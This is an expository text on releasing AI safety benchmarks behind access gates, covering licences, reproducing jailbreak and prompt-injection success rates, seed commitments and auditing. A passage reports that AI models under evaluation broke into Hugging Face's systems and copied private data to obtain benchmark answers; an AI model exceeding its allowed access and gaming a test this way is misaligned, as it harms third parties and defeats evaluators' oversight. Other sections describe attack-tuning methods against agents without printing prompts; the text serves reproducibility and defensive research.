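Young and Moody have also had to request access to other researchers' collections. When they finished *Code as a Weapon*, their requests for MCGMark and MOCHA were still under review, so they left both out. (Their review of thirteen collections lists MCGMark's prompts as MCGTest, so MOCHA may not be the only gated collection there.) We can't estimate a response rate from two pending requests, and the paper doesn't say how long they had been waiting. But the requests show that gating can reduce what other researchers' benchmarks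 cover when they can't wait for access.

Once a year, a team could publish how many access requests it received, how many it granted, refused or left unanswered, and the median wait. This would take a few minutes with a decent log, and it would let readers judge whether the team grants access in practice.

Affiliation requirements mainly exclude independent researchers, but they also tend to exclude small companies that want to test a product and have no research record. A team worried about oversight can ask these applicants to name a referee or accept stricter storage terms instead of turning them away.

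Rules based on country are even cruder. Three of the five judge models in *Code as a Weapon* come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, all Chinese companies. Excluding China would keep those companies from testing their models on a collection that their models helped to label. Sanctions or export rules may sometimes require a team to exclude a country, and its institution can advise on that. The team should then publish the rule so that people it can't approve don't spend time applying. Where no law requires exclusion, the requester's purpose and safeguards are better grounds for a decision than their country.

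### Comparing the kinds of gate

Hugging Face offers automatic and manual approval. With automatic approval, a logged-in user gets access as soon as they share their contact details and accept the terms. With manual approval, the dataset's owner decides on each request.

| Kind of gate | Cost to the team | Delay for the requester | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the author | Nothing to set up, then some time for every request | Depends on one person | As good as the author's judgement; often no written terms |
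| Automatic approval | Low | Almost none | Keeps out casual visitors and many web crawlers; leaves a list of accounts |
| Manual approval | Regular reviewing for as long as the dataset exists | Days or more, if someone is reviewing | Can stop people with no plausible purpose, but not a good liar |
| Formal data-use agreement | Legal or administrative staff on both sides | Often weeks or longer | Names an institution that answers for the recipient |

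Automatic approval suits a test set that the team mainly wants to keep out of training data. It does little against attackers, who can simply click "I agree". Manual approval makes more sense for tuned attack prompts. A formal agreement is worth the effort for the small amount of material that could realistically cause a catastrophe. A team could use all three for different files.

An email gate can be reasonable for a very small release. In *ADVERSA*, only four of fifteen conversations ended in a successful attack, and three of those succeeded on the first message. The most sensitive material is therefore a handful of prompts, too few to justify building a request portal.

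The gate in *ADVERSA* has a different weakness. *ADVERSA* lists its fine-tuned attacker model as part of the release. If the model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can generate new attack prompts without asking, so the gate mostly withholds the record of which prompts worked on which model. That record is most useful to the companies that run those models, but the author didn't notify them before publication because the attacks used well-known kinds of framing and revealed no new technical weakness. Yet the author withheld the prompts because their exact wording could help an attacker. A team that gates attacks on named products should send them to the developers without waiting for a request.

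### Two banks of malicious-code prompts

Young and Moody built two collections with similar content but different terms. The smaller is *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, and the larger is *Code as a Weapon*. Both add code-or-knowledge labels to prompts from earlier public collections.

| | Smaller bank | Larger bank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,554 | 6,675 |
| Access to prompt text | Gated, for "bona fide researchers" who apply | Gated, with manual approval |
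| Terms for the prompt text | Those of each original source | Those of each original source |
| Code and labels | MIT, in a public repository | OpenRAIL++ with an added clause, in the gated repository |
| Prompts from sources that the team lists as MIT-licensed | 761 (49%) | 4,345 (65%) |

The last row shows the conflict between licence and gate. Young and Moody can refuse to hand over the MIT-licensed prompts, but the MIT licence allows anyone who gets them to republish them. They forbid harmful uses in the smaller bank's ethics statement "regardless of whether it is technically permitted by the license", so they evidently saw that the licence might permit such uses. Whether that sentence binds anyone depends on whether applicants have to accept it before they get the files.

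Even the licence labels are uncertain. Both banks list CySecBench as MIT-licensed, but the same researchers' review of thirteen collections lists it as CC BY 4.0. This makes little difference here because both licences allow republication. The conflict over RedCode matters more because the review lists it as CC BY 4.0, which allows any use, while *Code as a Weapon* describes research-use terms.

Another problem with the smaller bank's gate is that people can rebuild much of the bank without getting access. The source collections are public, and Young and Moody planned to publish the labels once the paper was final. They note that researchers can reconstruct a companion set of 388 knowledge prompts from AdvBench and the published labels. The same approach would presumably recover most of the main bank.

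*Code as a Weapon* closes that route by keeping the labels in the gated repository with the prompts, so nobody can recompute the reported agreement between judges without approval. The fix is also incomplete, because the two banks' judges classified 3,133 prompts in common and agreed on 94.45% of them. The smaller bank's MIT-licensed labels could therefore substitute for nearly half of the larger bank's.

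Before opening access to the smaller bank, Young and Moody planned to notify the maintainers of all four source collections and give them fourteen days to review the release. This notice is a courtesy for the MIT-licensed sources, but it gives the owners of RMCBench and MalwareBench, which had no explicit licence, a real chance to object. Their silence wouldn't amount to permission, and Young and Moody rely on fair use for those prompts.

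The maintainers also commit to a takedown procedure. If a source's author asks for removal, they will acknowledge the request within five business days and delete the prompt text within thirty. They will keep the labels and identifiers so that the paper's statistics still add up. This is a sensible template, and it stops new applicants from getting the text. It covers copies that approved recipients already hold only if the terms of access require them to delete withdrawn items and the maintainers have a log of whom to notify.

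### H4rm3l and results about gated prompts

People who publish results about a gated benchmark can accidentally weaken its gate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* page avoids this by giving identifiers in place of the gated questions. The page covers jailbreaks built by applying 113 attack programs to 50 requests from AdvBench. It lists an MIT licence, and if that licence covers the prompts, the lab could have republished them but chose to respect the gate.

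But the page still shows attack wording, because the lab prints the models' answers to its sample items and each answer record includes the rewritten attack prompt. The gate was presumably meant to protect these prompts. The text the lab does withhold is largely public already, since the plain requests behind the attacks come from AdvBench, which anyone can download.

This looks like an oversight, which probably happened because the prompts were in a field labelled as the answer. Any benchmark that stores whole conversations could have the same problem. Terms of access should cover prompts wherever they appear, including in transcripts, log files and a judge model's explanations. Before publishing results, a recipient can search the files for a few distinctive phrases from the gated prompts.

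### Use-restricted licences and licence drift

The OpenRAIL++ licence on *Code as a Weapon* allows research, safety testing and commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses, including mass surveillance and developing systems that generate malicious software. Anyone who builds on the licensed material must pass on these restrictions. Young and Moody added a clause against training any AI system whose main or advertised purpose is to produce working malware. The clause exempts "sanctioned" safety evaluation, red-teaming or research, but they don't say who does the sanctioning. A model like the attacker in *ADVERSA* could plausibly qualify for the exception during training, and someone else could then misuse it.

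The licence covers only the code, labels and documentation that Young and Moody contributed. The prompts keep their original terms. Someone who removes the labels and trains a malware generator on the 4,345 MIT-licensed prompts may be breaking the access terms, if those forbid it, but probably isn't breaking the licence on the prompts.

Restrictions like these also tend to get lost as people reuse the material. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this for AI models in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an earlier audit by the group that later examined permissive labels. They took the 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python programs that use them. They analysed the structure of each file to find code that runs the model, which excluded programs that only mention it in a comment. They then compared the model's licence with those in the program's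 repository, using a table of which licences are compatible.

Of 362,424 links from a model to a repository, 128,568 (35.5%) had conflicting licences. In most of these (109,214), the model had a licence written specifically for machine learning, which often restricts use, and the repository had a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the repositories that used such models kept a machine-learning licence.

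Jewitt and colleagues describe the 35.5% as restrictive clauses that developers eliminated by switching to permissive terms. This is slightly too strong, because 2,117 of the conflicts involve a change from a permissive licence to the public domain, which mainly removes duties such as giving credit.

A bigger doubt is whether all the machine-learning cases are violations. On the researchers' reading, these licences commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. As with the copyright notices in the later audit, a program that only downloads the model when it runs may not have that duty. Two other compatibility tables, applied for comparison, found conflicts in only 3.2% and 1.1% of the links. Leaving out the pairs of machine-learning and permissive licences brings the researchers' own rate down to a similar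 level:

(128,568 − 109,214) / 362,424 = 5.3%

The step from a dataset to a model trained on it is closer to what happens to a prompt collection. The conflict rate at that step was 17.5%, and few of the conflicts (560 of 13,921) involved a dataset under a machine-learning licence and a model under a permissive one. Fewer datasets than models have machine-learning licences in the first place.

The audit checked labels and didn't search for misuse, so it can't show that anyone did what a licence forbade. But even if many of the 109,214 cases are lawful, a developer who finds an MIT licence in a repository has little reason to suspect that the model used there has a list of forbidden uses. A benchmark team should expect later users to miss its own restrictions in the same way. A use-restricted licence still helps against direct recipients, but if the team needs every user to know the restriction,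 it should forbid redistribution and require each new user to apply for access.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Public statements about the breach don't establish whether the models reached any gated dataset.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and was still working out whether the breach had affected partner or customer data. "Internal" most naturally refers to the company's own data, and a gated dataset usually belongs to a user of the site, but the wording doesn't establish whether any gated datasets were accessed.

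OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. According to the company's statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026), the models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym's datasets and solutions, and gained access to "secret information" that they could use to cheat. The information could be benchmark answers, but the statement doesn't identify the files or where Hugging Face kept them. In its later technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that details were still emerging and that the intrusion had extended to another company, Modal Labs.

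The breach is therefore not evidence that gated prompts leaked or that gates held. Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly, so a team that had gated files on the site in July 2026 should check for a message and ask the company if unsure.

The breach shows the limits of an access form. According to Hugging Face, the intruders got in through a malicious dataset that exploited the site's system for processing datasets, so careful screening of applicants would not have stopped them. The intruders were the models taking the test, and they were trying to get a better score, a motive teams usually expect from a model's developer.

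If a leak of the hidden answers or attacks would do serious damage, a team can encrypt the files before uploading them and send approved recipients the key outside the hosting site. Someone who breaks into the site then gets files they can't read. Recipients can't preview the data or load it directly from the site, but this is a minor inconvenience when the test set is hard to replace.

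## Checking results when seeds and attack parameters are withheld

Readers without access to the gated files still have to decide how much to trust a published attack success rate. People use "reproduce" to mean at least four different checks, and withholding a file prevents only some of them.

| Check | What the checker needs | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the tables from saved records | The verdict on every item and a list of exclusions; the model responses too, to check the scorer | Wrong sums, wrong denominators, undisclosed exclusions, bad verdicts | A faulty test that produced genuine records |
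| Rerun the same items | The finished attack prompts, the harness, the scorer and the same version of the model | Harness faults, lost or invented responses, unstable verdicts | A result that depends on these particular items |
| Repeat the method with new random seeds | The seed prompts, attack code and attack parameters | A lucky or hand-picked set of items | A mistake in the shared code |
| Have an auditor inspect the withheld files | Access, time, and the freedom to publish bad news | Differences between what the team described and what it ran | Anything the team deleted or never recorded |

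### Recomputing the published tables

Anyone can regenerate the tables in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) by scoring the stored model responses again, without paying for any model calls. The paper's benchmark, AP2-WhisperBench, has 1,544 scenarios that test whether text in a merchant's product listing can mislead AI agents that shop and pay on people's behalf. For every model call, the harness logs an identifier, the cost and a SHA-256 digest of the raw response, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the response changes.

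The digests let a reader confirm that a response file hasn't changed since the team computed them. But a team that edited a response could compute a new digest to match. It's safer to compute one digest of the entire log and print it somewhere the team can't alter later, such as the published paper.

Access to the model's responses, as well as the verdicts, helps readers catch scoring errors. One attack at first seemed to fail completely against Gemini 2.5 Pro because the harness cut replies off at 300 tokens, before the model named a product, and the scorer counted the truncated replies as refusals. With a higher limit, the attack succeeded 61.9% of the time. A reader with only the verdicts would have had no reason to doubt the initial result.

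Readers can sometimes check a result by adding up the numbers in the paper. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, by Nicholas Saban, presents a browser-agent benchmark of 793 episodes, with 24 multi-step tasks on eight mock websites and 56 hand-written attack templates. Its main result is that no attack succeeded in 140 multi-step episodes against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The raw count was two successes in 158, but Saban excluded a banking task because its correct answer had changed partway through the experiment. However, the valid attack episodes he describes for each phase add up to 136 (32 + 40 + 24 + 40), not 140. The other four may be control episodes with no attack, which anyone can check in the released logs. The difference hardly affects the result, since the 95% upper limit on the success rate moves from 2.6% to 2.7%.

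Genuine records can still be misleading. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an experiment that was meant to measure many different attempts at each harmful request, but one of its attack programs had been sending the same prompt every time. The paper describes the defect as "invisible in stored outputs" because every response was real. A count of the distinct prompts revealed it. A team that has to withhold its prompts can still publish that count.

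### Rerunning the same items

People can rerun a test only if the tested model is still available. Saban had planned to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which two earlier papers had attacked, but Anthropic retired it first. Downloadable models don't have this problem, as long as someone keeps a copy.

Anyone checking a result also needs to know exactly which items the team used. AP2-WhisperBench has three rounds of phrasing for two of its attack types, and each scenario is tagged with its round. Louck and colleagues promise never to change a round after publishing it. With the same model and scorer, changing only the wording raised one attack's success rate from 32% in the first round to 60% in the second and 90% in the third. Someone who tested a model without specifying the round could get a very different number from the published one and not know why.

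They describe the public scenarios as a development set because developers can train on them. If that starts to happen, they plan to withhold the labels for a new round and announce a dated evaluation window. At publication, they withhold only the attack text for flaws they have reported to a vendor that are still within the disclosure period. Rerunning the tests is cheap, as testing eight models on the 1,440 core scenarios cost $7.35. A rerun won't reproduce every response, though, because users can't fix the random seed in the Gemini and Claude services.

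Two runs can have the same attack success rate but different verdicts on many individual items. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examines seven AI agents on Agent Security Bench and traces changes in the results to the hash seed, a random setting that altered the order in which the harness listed an agent's tools. For Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 14.2% of verdicts differed between two seed values, although the attack success rate varied by only 5 points across five values. For Gemma-3-27B, 7% of verdicts differed between two runs that both had an attack success rate of 8.2%. No verdict changed in the 5,439 comparisons where the tools happened to be listed in the same order.

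Few teams would think to report this setting or deliberately withhold it, so anyone rerunning the evaluation should compare verdicts item by item. Matching totals can hide a difference in the setup.

Rerunning gets harder when the items belong to other people. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, combined 13 public sources of "skills", which are installable packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. Their benchmark has several layers:

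- a register of the sources, with the exact version, licence and redistribution status of each
- a manifest of 182,699 records, each with its original label, its origin and its digests
- a core of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills, which the team uses for its main results
- auxiliary records with weaker evidence or no usable file, which it keeps for auditing

The team tracks whether a skill is in the benchmark separately from whether anyone may redistribute it. With the version numbers and digests, a researcher could collect files from the original sources and confirm that they match, even if the team can't redistribute them. But this wouldn't recover the whole benchmark. Two sources had published labels without the malicious files, and the team got 236 files from snapshots supplied by the original researchers, whom anyone else would also have to ask.

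### How much the settings matter

Suppose a team reports an attack success rate of 81% but withholds the settings. Another researcher rebuilds the attack with reasonable settings and gets 16%. Both numbers could be right, even though the second result looks like a failed replication.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found this spread in an attack that disguises requests in a code. They tried 36 combinations of two settings on Mistral-7B, a small downloadable model, with 100 harmful requests. The best combination succeeded 81% of the time, the average was 15.94%, and the worst never succeeded. They propose two measures to report alongside the best result:

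Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate = (81 − 15.94) / 81 = 0.803

Union Coverage = share of requests that succeeded under at least one combination = 100%

A sensitivity of 0 means that every combination works equally well. In a different attack, a language model rewrites the prompt over several rounds. The best of nine combinations for this attack succeeded 69% of the time and the mean success rate was 39.7%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.425.

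Both measures depend on choices the team makes. Adding bad combinations to the grid lowers the mean and raises the sensitivity. In the 36-combination experiment, most of the grid barely worked. Union Coverage rises as more combinations are tried, partly because each one adds another chance of a scoring error. If a scorer wrongly flagged 2% of safe responses, independently each time, a request on which the attack never succeeded would still have a 52% chance of at least one false success in 36 attempts.

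A team that withholds its parameters can still use the measures by publishing the success rate for "setting A", "setting B" and so on without saying what the settings are. The researcher who got 16% would then know that this is an ordinary result for an untuned attack. An attacker would learn only that tuning is worthwhile, which most attackers could guess.

The scorer's settings can change the result just as much. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested four attacks on five models and varied the judge model's temperature, which controls how random its verdicts are. In some tests, they counted an attack as successful only if the judge called the response harmful ten times in a row. With the temperature at 0, asking ten times made no difference. Raising it to 1 lowered success rates by 15 to 54 percentage points, with the largest drop from 86% to 32%. (The paper's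 introduction calls the 54-point change an increase, which contradicts its results.) The figures are rough because the evaluation set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved a rate by 10 points.

The choice of scorer can matter as much as its temperature. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent unmodified harmful requests. The success rate was 100% when they counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, 50% when a language model graded the responses, and 42% when the researchers informally read the responses themselves.

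A team that withholds its attack parameters should still publish the number of attempts per request, the rule for counting a success, the number of verdicts it required and the judge's temperature. None of these helps an attacker much. A team that keeps part of its scorer secret, as MLCommons does, has to rely on auditors to check whatever it leaves out.

### The audit of six browser-agent papers

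Saban built his benchmark partly to find out whether anyone could still check the high success rates other researchers had reported for attacks on computer-using agents. He examined six papers, which present RL-Hammer, WASP, TRAP, RedTeamCUA, MUZZLE and a pop-up attack. For each, he recorded whether the tested model was still available in April 2026, whether the optimised attack text was public, and whether an outsider could regenerate the main number.

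| Attack | Reported success | Tested models still available | Attack text public | Can an outsider regenerate the number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 98% and 26% | One of two, as a legacy model | No | Only with the released attacker model |
| WASP | 58.3%, for an intermediate step | No | No | No |
| TRAP | 25% on average | Some | No | Partly |
| RedTeamCUA | 42.9% and 60% | One of two | No | No |
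| MUZZLE | "High" | Some | No | Partly |
| Pop-ups | 86% | Yes, as a legacy model | Partly | Partly |

Saban concludes that four of the six combine a retired model with unreleased attack text and are permanently unreproducible in full, but his table doesn't quite support this. Only WASP has neither a tested model still available nor public attack text, and he gives an unqualified "no" to only two of the six. His finding that none of the six teams had fully released its optimised text is firmer.

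Without that text, he wrote his own versions of the techniques from the papers' descriptions. His versions failed in all 40 attempts on the newer models. He thinks the main reason is that automated optimisation finds odd wording that hand-written attacks lack. That may be true, but he changed both the wording and the model, so the newer models could also explain the failures. Anthropic's tests suggest that the model matters a lot, since one of its browser attacks succeeded 49.36% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the optimised text on the new models, or the hand-written text on the old ones.

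Saban also ran an automated search that appended random text to his attacks, and it failed in all 100 episodes. He says that either outcome would have supported his explanation, so the experiment was a weak test of it. In a separate test with coding agents, hand-written attacks succeeded in 40 of 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4, so the browser results don't mean that the models are robust in general.

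He recommends that researchers release either the optimised text or the model that writes it. A team that considers this too dangerous could instead offer to run its private attack on new models for others. This would at least show whether a lower success rate comes from the newer model or from a weaker copy of the attack.

### Repeating the method with new seeds

Two honest runs with different random seeds will give different numbers, so a checker has to know how big a gap to expect. Suppose a benchmark has 500 independent items and an attack success rate of 30%:

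Standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500) = 0.0205

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.0205 ≈ 4.0 percentage points

A second run also has a margin of 4 points. The two errors partly cancel on average, so the gap between the runs has a margin of √2 × 4.0 ≈ 5.7 points rather than 8. A result of 34% from a replicator isn't evidence that anything is wrong.

But the items usually aren't independent. The team may have made its 500 items by applying five attack variants to each of 100 seed prompts. If the model is strict about a prompt's topic, all five attacks built from that prompt tend to fail. If the correlation between items from the same prompt is ρ, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. When ρ is 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large, and the 500 items carry as much information as about 227 independent ones.

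| How the second run differs | Gap that chance alone can produce (95%) |
|---|---|
| 500 new independent items | 5.7 points |
| 100 new seed prompts, five variants of each | 8.4 points |
| Same 100 seed prompts, new random choices for each variant | 4.8 points |

The gap is smallest with the same seed prompts because both runs have the same hard and easy requests. Reusing those prompts is better for finding mistakes in the original run, and using new ones is better for testing whether the result holds for other requests.

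Accounting for shared origins can considerably widen the uncertainty in a result. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested whether AI agents are better at exploiting or repairing 209 publicly disclosed software flaws, which came from only 46 code repositories. One system's success rate was 22.5 percentage points lower for repairs than for attacks. Treating the flaws as independent gave a 95% interval of 13.9 to 30.8 points for this difference. Grouping them by repository widened the interval to 6.8 to 38.0 points.

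A team can also estimate the variation without any new model calls. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) simulated 10,000 reruns by resampling its existing results. It resampled both the attack runs, each of which had its own seed, and the test items, because resampling only the items would have left out the variation due to chance in the attack search.

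Chance in the attack search can affect results more than inconsistency in the scorer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same attack search three times with different seeds and compared which requests succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. When one set of responses was graded twice, the verdicts had a correlation of 0.93, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the attack.

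It is less clear how many seeds are enough. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes a security-testing program that made between 0 and 16 findings, depending on the seed and configuration, and reports that the average steadied after three or four of its five seeds. But a running average over five values almost has to steady, because the fifth value counts for only a fifth of it. Monteuuis and colleagues also suggest at least three seeds. Three is a sensible minimum if the team publishes the result of every run, so that readers can see the spread.

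Rerunning an experiment with new seeds can't reveal a weakness that every run shares. Wang and colleagues trained a program to detect malicious skills, and it scored 0.932 out of 1 on a random split of their data. On skills from sources absent from its training data, it scored 0.665 and flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones as malicious. Repeating the random split with a new seed would probably have produced a score close to 0.93 again.

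### Committing to a secret seed

A commitment to a random seed is a digest that the team publishes while the number is still secret. The simplest version works like this:

1. The team chooses a random seed and computes its SHA-256 digest.
2. It publishes the digest and keeps the number private.
3. When the benchmark retires, it publishes the number.
4. Anyone can compute the digest of that number and check that it matches.

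The team can't switch to a different number in the meantime, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same SHA-256 digest.

This version doesn't keep the seed secret, however. Many programs use 32-bit seeds, which have 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible values. An outsider can compute the digest of every value and look for a match, which takes about seven minutes at ten million digests a second.

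The team can fix this by drawing a second secret value of 256 random bits and computing the digest of the seed and this value together. An outsider would then have to guess both, which is infeasible. The team reveals both at the end. It should record exactly how it joined them and back up the long value, because without that value it can't prove that the seed matches the digest.

Digests of anything with few possible values have the same problem. If a team published a bare digest of the settings it chose from a known grid of 36 combinations, anyone could find them in at most 36 guesses. Likewise, MLCommons' seed prompts come from its public practice set, so if it published a bare digest of each one, anyone could identify them all by hashing that set.

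A team can publish a digest for every item using a keyed hash, which mixes the same long secret value into each one. Outsiders can't test their guesses without the secret, but identical prompts still produce identical digests. If *Depth, Not Breadth* had included such digests, readers could have spotted its repeated prompt without seeing any of the prompts.

### Preventing a team from choosing a favourable seed

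A commitment proves that the team fixed the seed in advance, but not that the team picked it fairly. A team could try 20 seeds, keep the one with the highest attack success rate and commit to it. In the example with 500 independent items and a true rate of 30%, the best of 20 seeds would give about 34% on average.

The team can rule this out by letting a later public event settle part of the seed. A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new random value at fixed times, which nobody should be able to predict. The procedure has five steps:

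1. Freeze everything else that affects the items, including the seed prompts, attack code, attack parameters and the rule for discarding garbled outputs.
2. Draw a 256-bit secret value. Publish a commitment to this value and the frozen files, and name the beacon and the exact future time whose value the team will use.
3. When the beacon publishes that value, join it to the secret value and compute the digest of the two. This digest is the random seed.
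4. Generate the items and run the test.
5. Show the secret value to an auditor at any time, and publish it when the benchmark retires.

The team can't gain by choosing its secret value carefully, because it doesn't know what value the beacon will add. Outsiders know the beacon's value but not the secret one, so they can't generate the items early, even if the attack code is public. The attack program has to accept a long seed, though, because outsiders could try every 32-bit seed.

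The team could still cheat by publishing several commitments in different places and later mentioning only the one that gave the best result, or by blaming a technical fault for a bad run and starting again with a new beacon value. It should therefore register one commitment for each version of the benchmark in a public place, and report every abandoned run with the reason. Because model responses also vary, the team could run the test several times and report only the best result, so the plan should state the number of runs in advance.

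Xiong and colleagues used public randomness in BulkPR-Bench, the coding benchmark discussed earlier. The agent being tested receives proposed code changes in batches and decides which to merge. Because it has to decide on some changes before it sees later ones, whoever sets the order could make the test easier or harder. The paper says a "committed public randomness beacon" determined the order and the neutral labels on the changes.

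This should prevent the team from choosing a convenient order, but the paper doesn't specify the beacon, the time of the draw or how the team turned the beacon's value into an order, so readers can't check the draw. The paper also doesn't mention a secret value. BulkPR-Bench may not need one, because the team kept the code changes private until the evaluation, but a jailbreak benchmark with public attack code would need one.

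In BulkPR-Bench, any change to a frozen file creates a new version, and the team has to repeat the affected integrity checks. The planned release also ties the published results to a digest of the file list and includes saved records that readers can use to rebuild the tables.

### Giving an auditor the withheld files

Outsiders can't check some results at all. Heldt and colleagues also tested AI agents in five private software environments containing flaws, some of them still unpatched. Publishing the tests could have helped attackers find the flaws. The paper therefore labels the environments "ENV-A" and so on, reports average scores for attack and repair, and withholds the test inputs and detailed scoring rules. Readers can compare the averages but can't rerun the tests or judge whether the scoring was fair.

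To make the private results more credible, Heldt and colleagues scored the tasks with fixed programs instead of judge models and also reported results for public flaws. They replayed some tests on four versions of the software: the vulnerable original, a candidate reference repair, the agent's repair and a deliberately broken copy. A sound security test should distinguish the vulnerable version from the repaired one, and a sound functionality test should reject the broken copy. An auditor of a jailbreak benchmark can similarly test the scorer on a few plain refusals and a few clearly harmful responses.

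The "verification audit" sampled 65 of 1,353 records to compare the agents' claims about their own work with the scores. It wasn't an independent inspection of the withheld files.

An independent auditor could start by regenerating the items from the secret seed and checking them against the commitment. The auditor could then compare the settings in the log with those in the team's private description, and read a random sample of responses. If the auditor reads 65 records and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 4.5% (with 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence level would take about 300 records with no errors.

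Exclusions deserve particular attention because a team can change its result by choosing which runs to count. Heldt and colleagues dropped 34 of 288 private task records and say they did so without regard to the scores. Outsiders have to take this on trust, but an auditor could check the stated reasons against the 34 records.

The auditor should also ask whether the withheld files stayed private. Heldt and colleagues write that OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset during the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, but don't say which data. A team that had files on Hugging Face can search public datasets for its canary strings.

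So far, only a member organisation has reviewed the attack code that MLCommons keeps for auditors. Members know the field and can start quickly, but they may sell or use the systems that the benchmark ranks. Auditors should publish a short report that names any such interest and lists which files they opened, how many items they regenerated and what the benchmark team declined to show them.

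## Putting the release together and maintaining it

A release plan that suits one conference can get a paper rejected at another. A team might submit a safety benchmark to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, or to a computer security conference such as USENIX Security or ACM CCS. NeurIPS and USENIX Security both want researchers to share their files, but they accept different reasons for withholding them.

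### What the conferences accept

The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets requires authors to submit their data and code in final form with the paper, and to make the dataset public by the deadline for the final version. NeurIPS (2026) makes an exception for gated access only if the gate is necessary for the public good and the team has an established access procedure. That procedure must be open to a large section of the public, give access quickly, and be guaranteed to run for many years. NeurIPS gives the example of PhysioNet, a medical-data site that admits anyone who learns and accepts its rules. A team that uses a gate for other purposes risks rejection without review.

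Tuned attacks on models that nobody can patch might pass the public-good test, though NeurIPS mentions only medical data. Many of the gates described earlier would fail the other tests. A lone author's email address isn't guaranteed to last, and MLCommons shows its private files only to authorised reviewers, not to a large section of the public.

A private held-out set is easier to reconcile with NeurIPS rules, which let a team keep one, for instance to avoid contamination, if the paper describes it and the public part of the dataset is the main contribution. The benchmark therefore has to be worth publishing without its hidden part.

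The checklist that NeurIPS attaches to every paper has looser rules for code. Authors may answer "no" to the question about providing code and data, and reviewers can't reject a paper just for missing code unless the code is central to the contribution. The checklist lists a new open-source benchmark as an example of this exception, so a benchmark team would have trouble withholding its harness. Every paper also needs some reasonable way for others to reproduce or verify its results.

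For new datasets, NeurIPS requires a Croissant file, a machine-readable description of the dataset that includes its licence, sources, known limitations and risks of misuse. For machine-generated data, authors should document "the seeds or prompts used or the synthetic data generator used". "Seeds" is again ambiguous, but it probably means starting examples rather than random seeds, because the guidelines also ask for a link to them as a source dataset. The second "or" seems to let a team name its generator without publishing the prompts.

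USENIX is more accommodating to teams with dangerous files. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 symposium lists "adversarial risk" among the reasons for not sharing something publicly. Every paper needs an Open Science appendix that says how to get each file or why the authors can't provide it. USENIX also asks authors to show reviewers the withheld files in confidence if at all possible.

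For the 2026 symposium, USENIX told reviewers to assess the authors' reason for withholding a file. Authors who failed to convince them had to share the file or lose the paper's place in the symposium. A team could restrict only its sensitive files. If it restricted any others, even after its paper was accepted, USENIX would withdraw the acceptance. USENIX recommended Zenodo, a research archive that can store a file permanently and still require permission to download it, and didn't accept GitHub for permanent storage.

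Under the same 2026 rules, a team with files it couldn't publish could ask the artifact evaluation committee to test them and try to reproduce the results. At least two committee members reviewed each submission and had to keep it confidential. For a small team with gated attack parameters, this is probably the cheapest independent check.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares six security conferences and is the clearest guide to CCS's ethics rules. CCS asks for an ethics discussion only where the research raises ethical issues, and refers authors to USENIX's 2026 guidance for the details. All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. The comparison doesn't cover CCS's rules on withheld files, so a team should check the current call before it plans a gate. CCS papers have a separate open-science section, which is the natural place to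 explain the gate.

### An audit of 54 papers on hacking agents

Happe and Cito also examined what authors do in practice, using 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for penetration testing (breaking into computer systems to find their weaknesses). They found 35 of the papers through a database search and the other 19 by following citations to two early papers in the field.

They coded each paper on eleven points drawn from the 2026 conference rules and the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research. The points include whether the paper has an ethics section, whether it recognises dual use (that criminals could use the agent too), how it protects the test environment, and what it releases. They coded most points as "explicit", "partial" or "absent". Happe coded all the papers, two language models coded them again from the same instructions, and both researchers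 reviewed every disagreement.

For release, they sorted the papers into categories:

| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| Publishes the source code | 21 (39%) |
| Prints attack prompts but doesn't publish the full code | 6 (11%) |
| Withholds or gates the code, and gives security as the reason | 4 (7%) |
| Says nothing about availability | 23 (43%) |

Half of the papers released code or prompts. Dual use was mentioned in 31 papers (57%), but only eight (15%) reported a concrete mitigation. A mitigation counted as concrete only if it involved reporting a vulnerability or a safeguard bypass to the company concerned, restricting access for security reasons, or advising defenders specifically on AI attackers.

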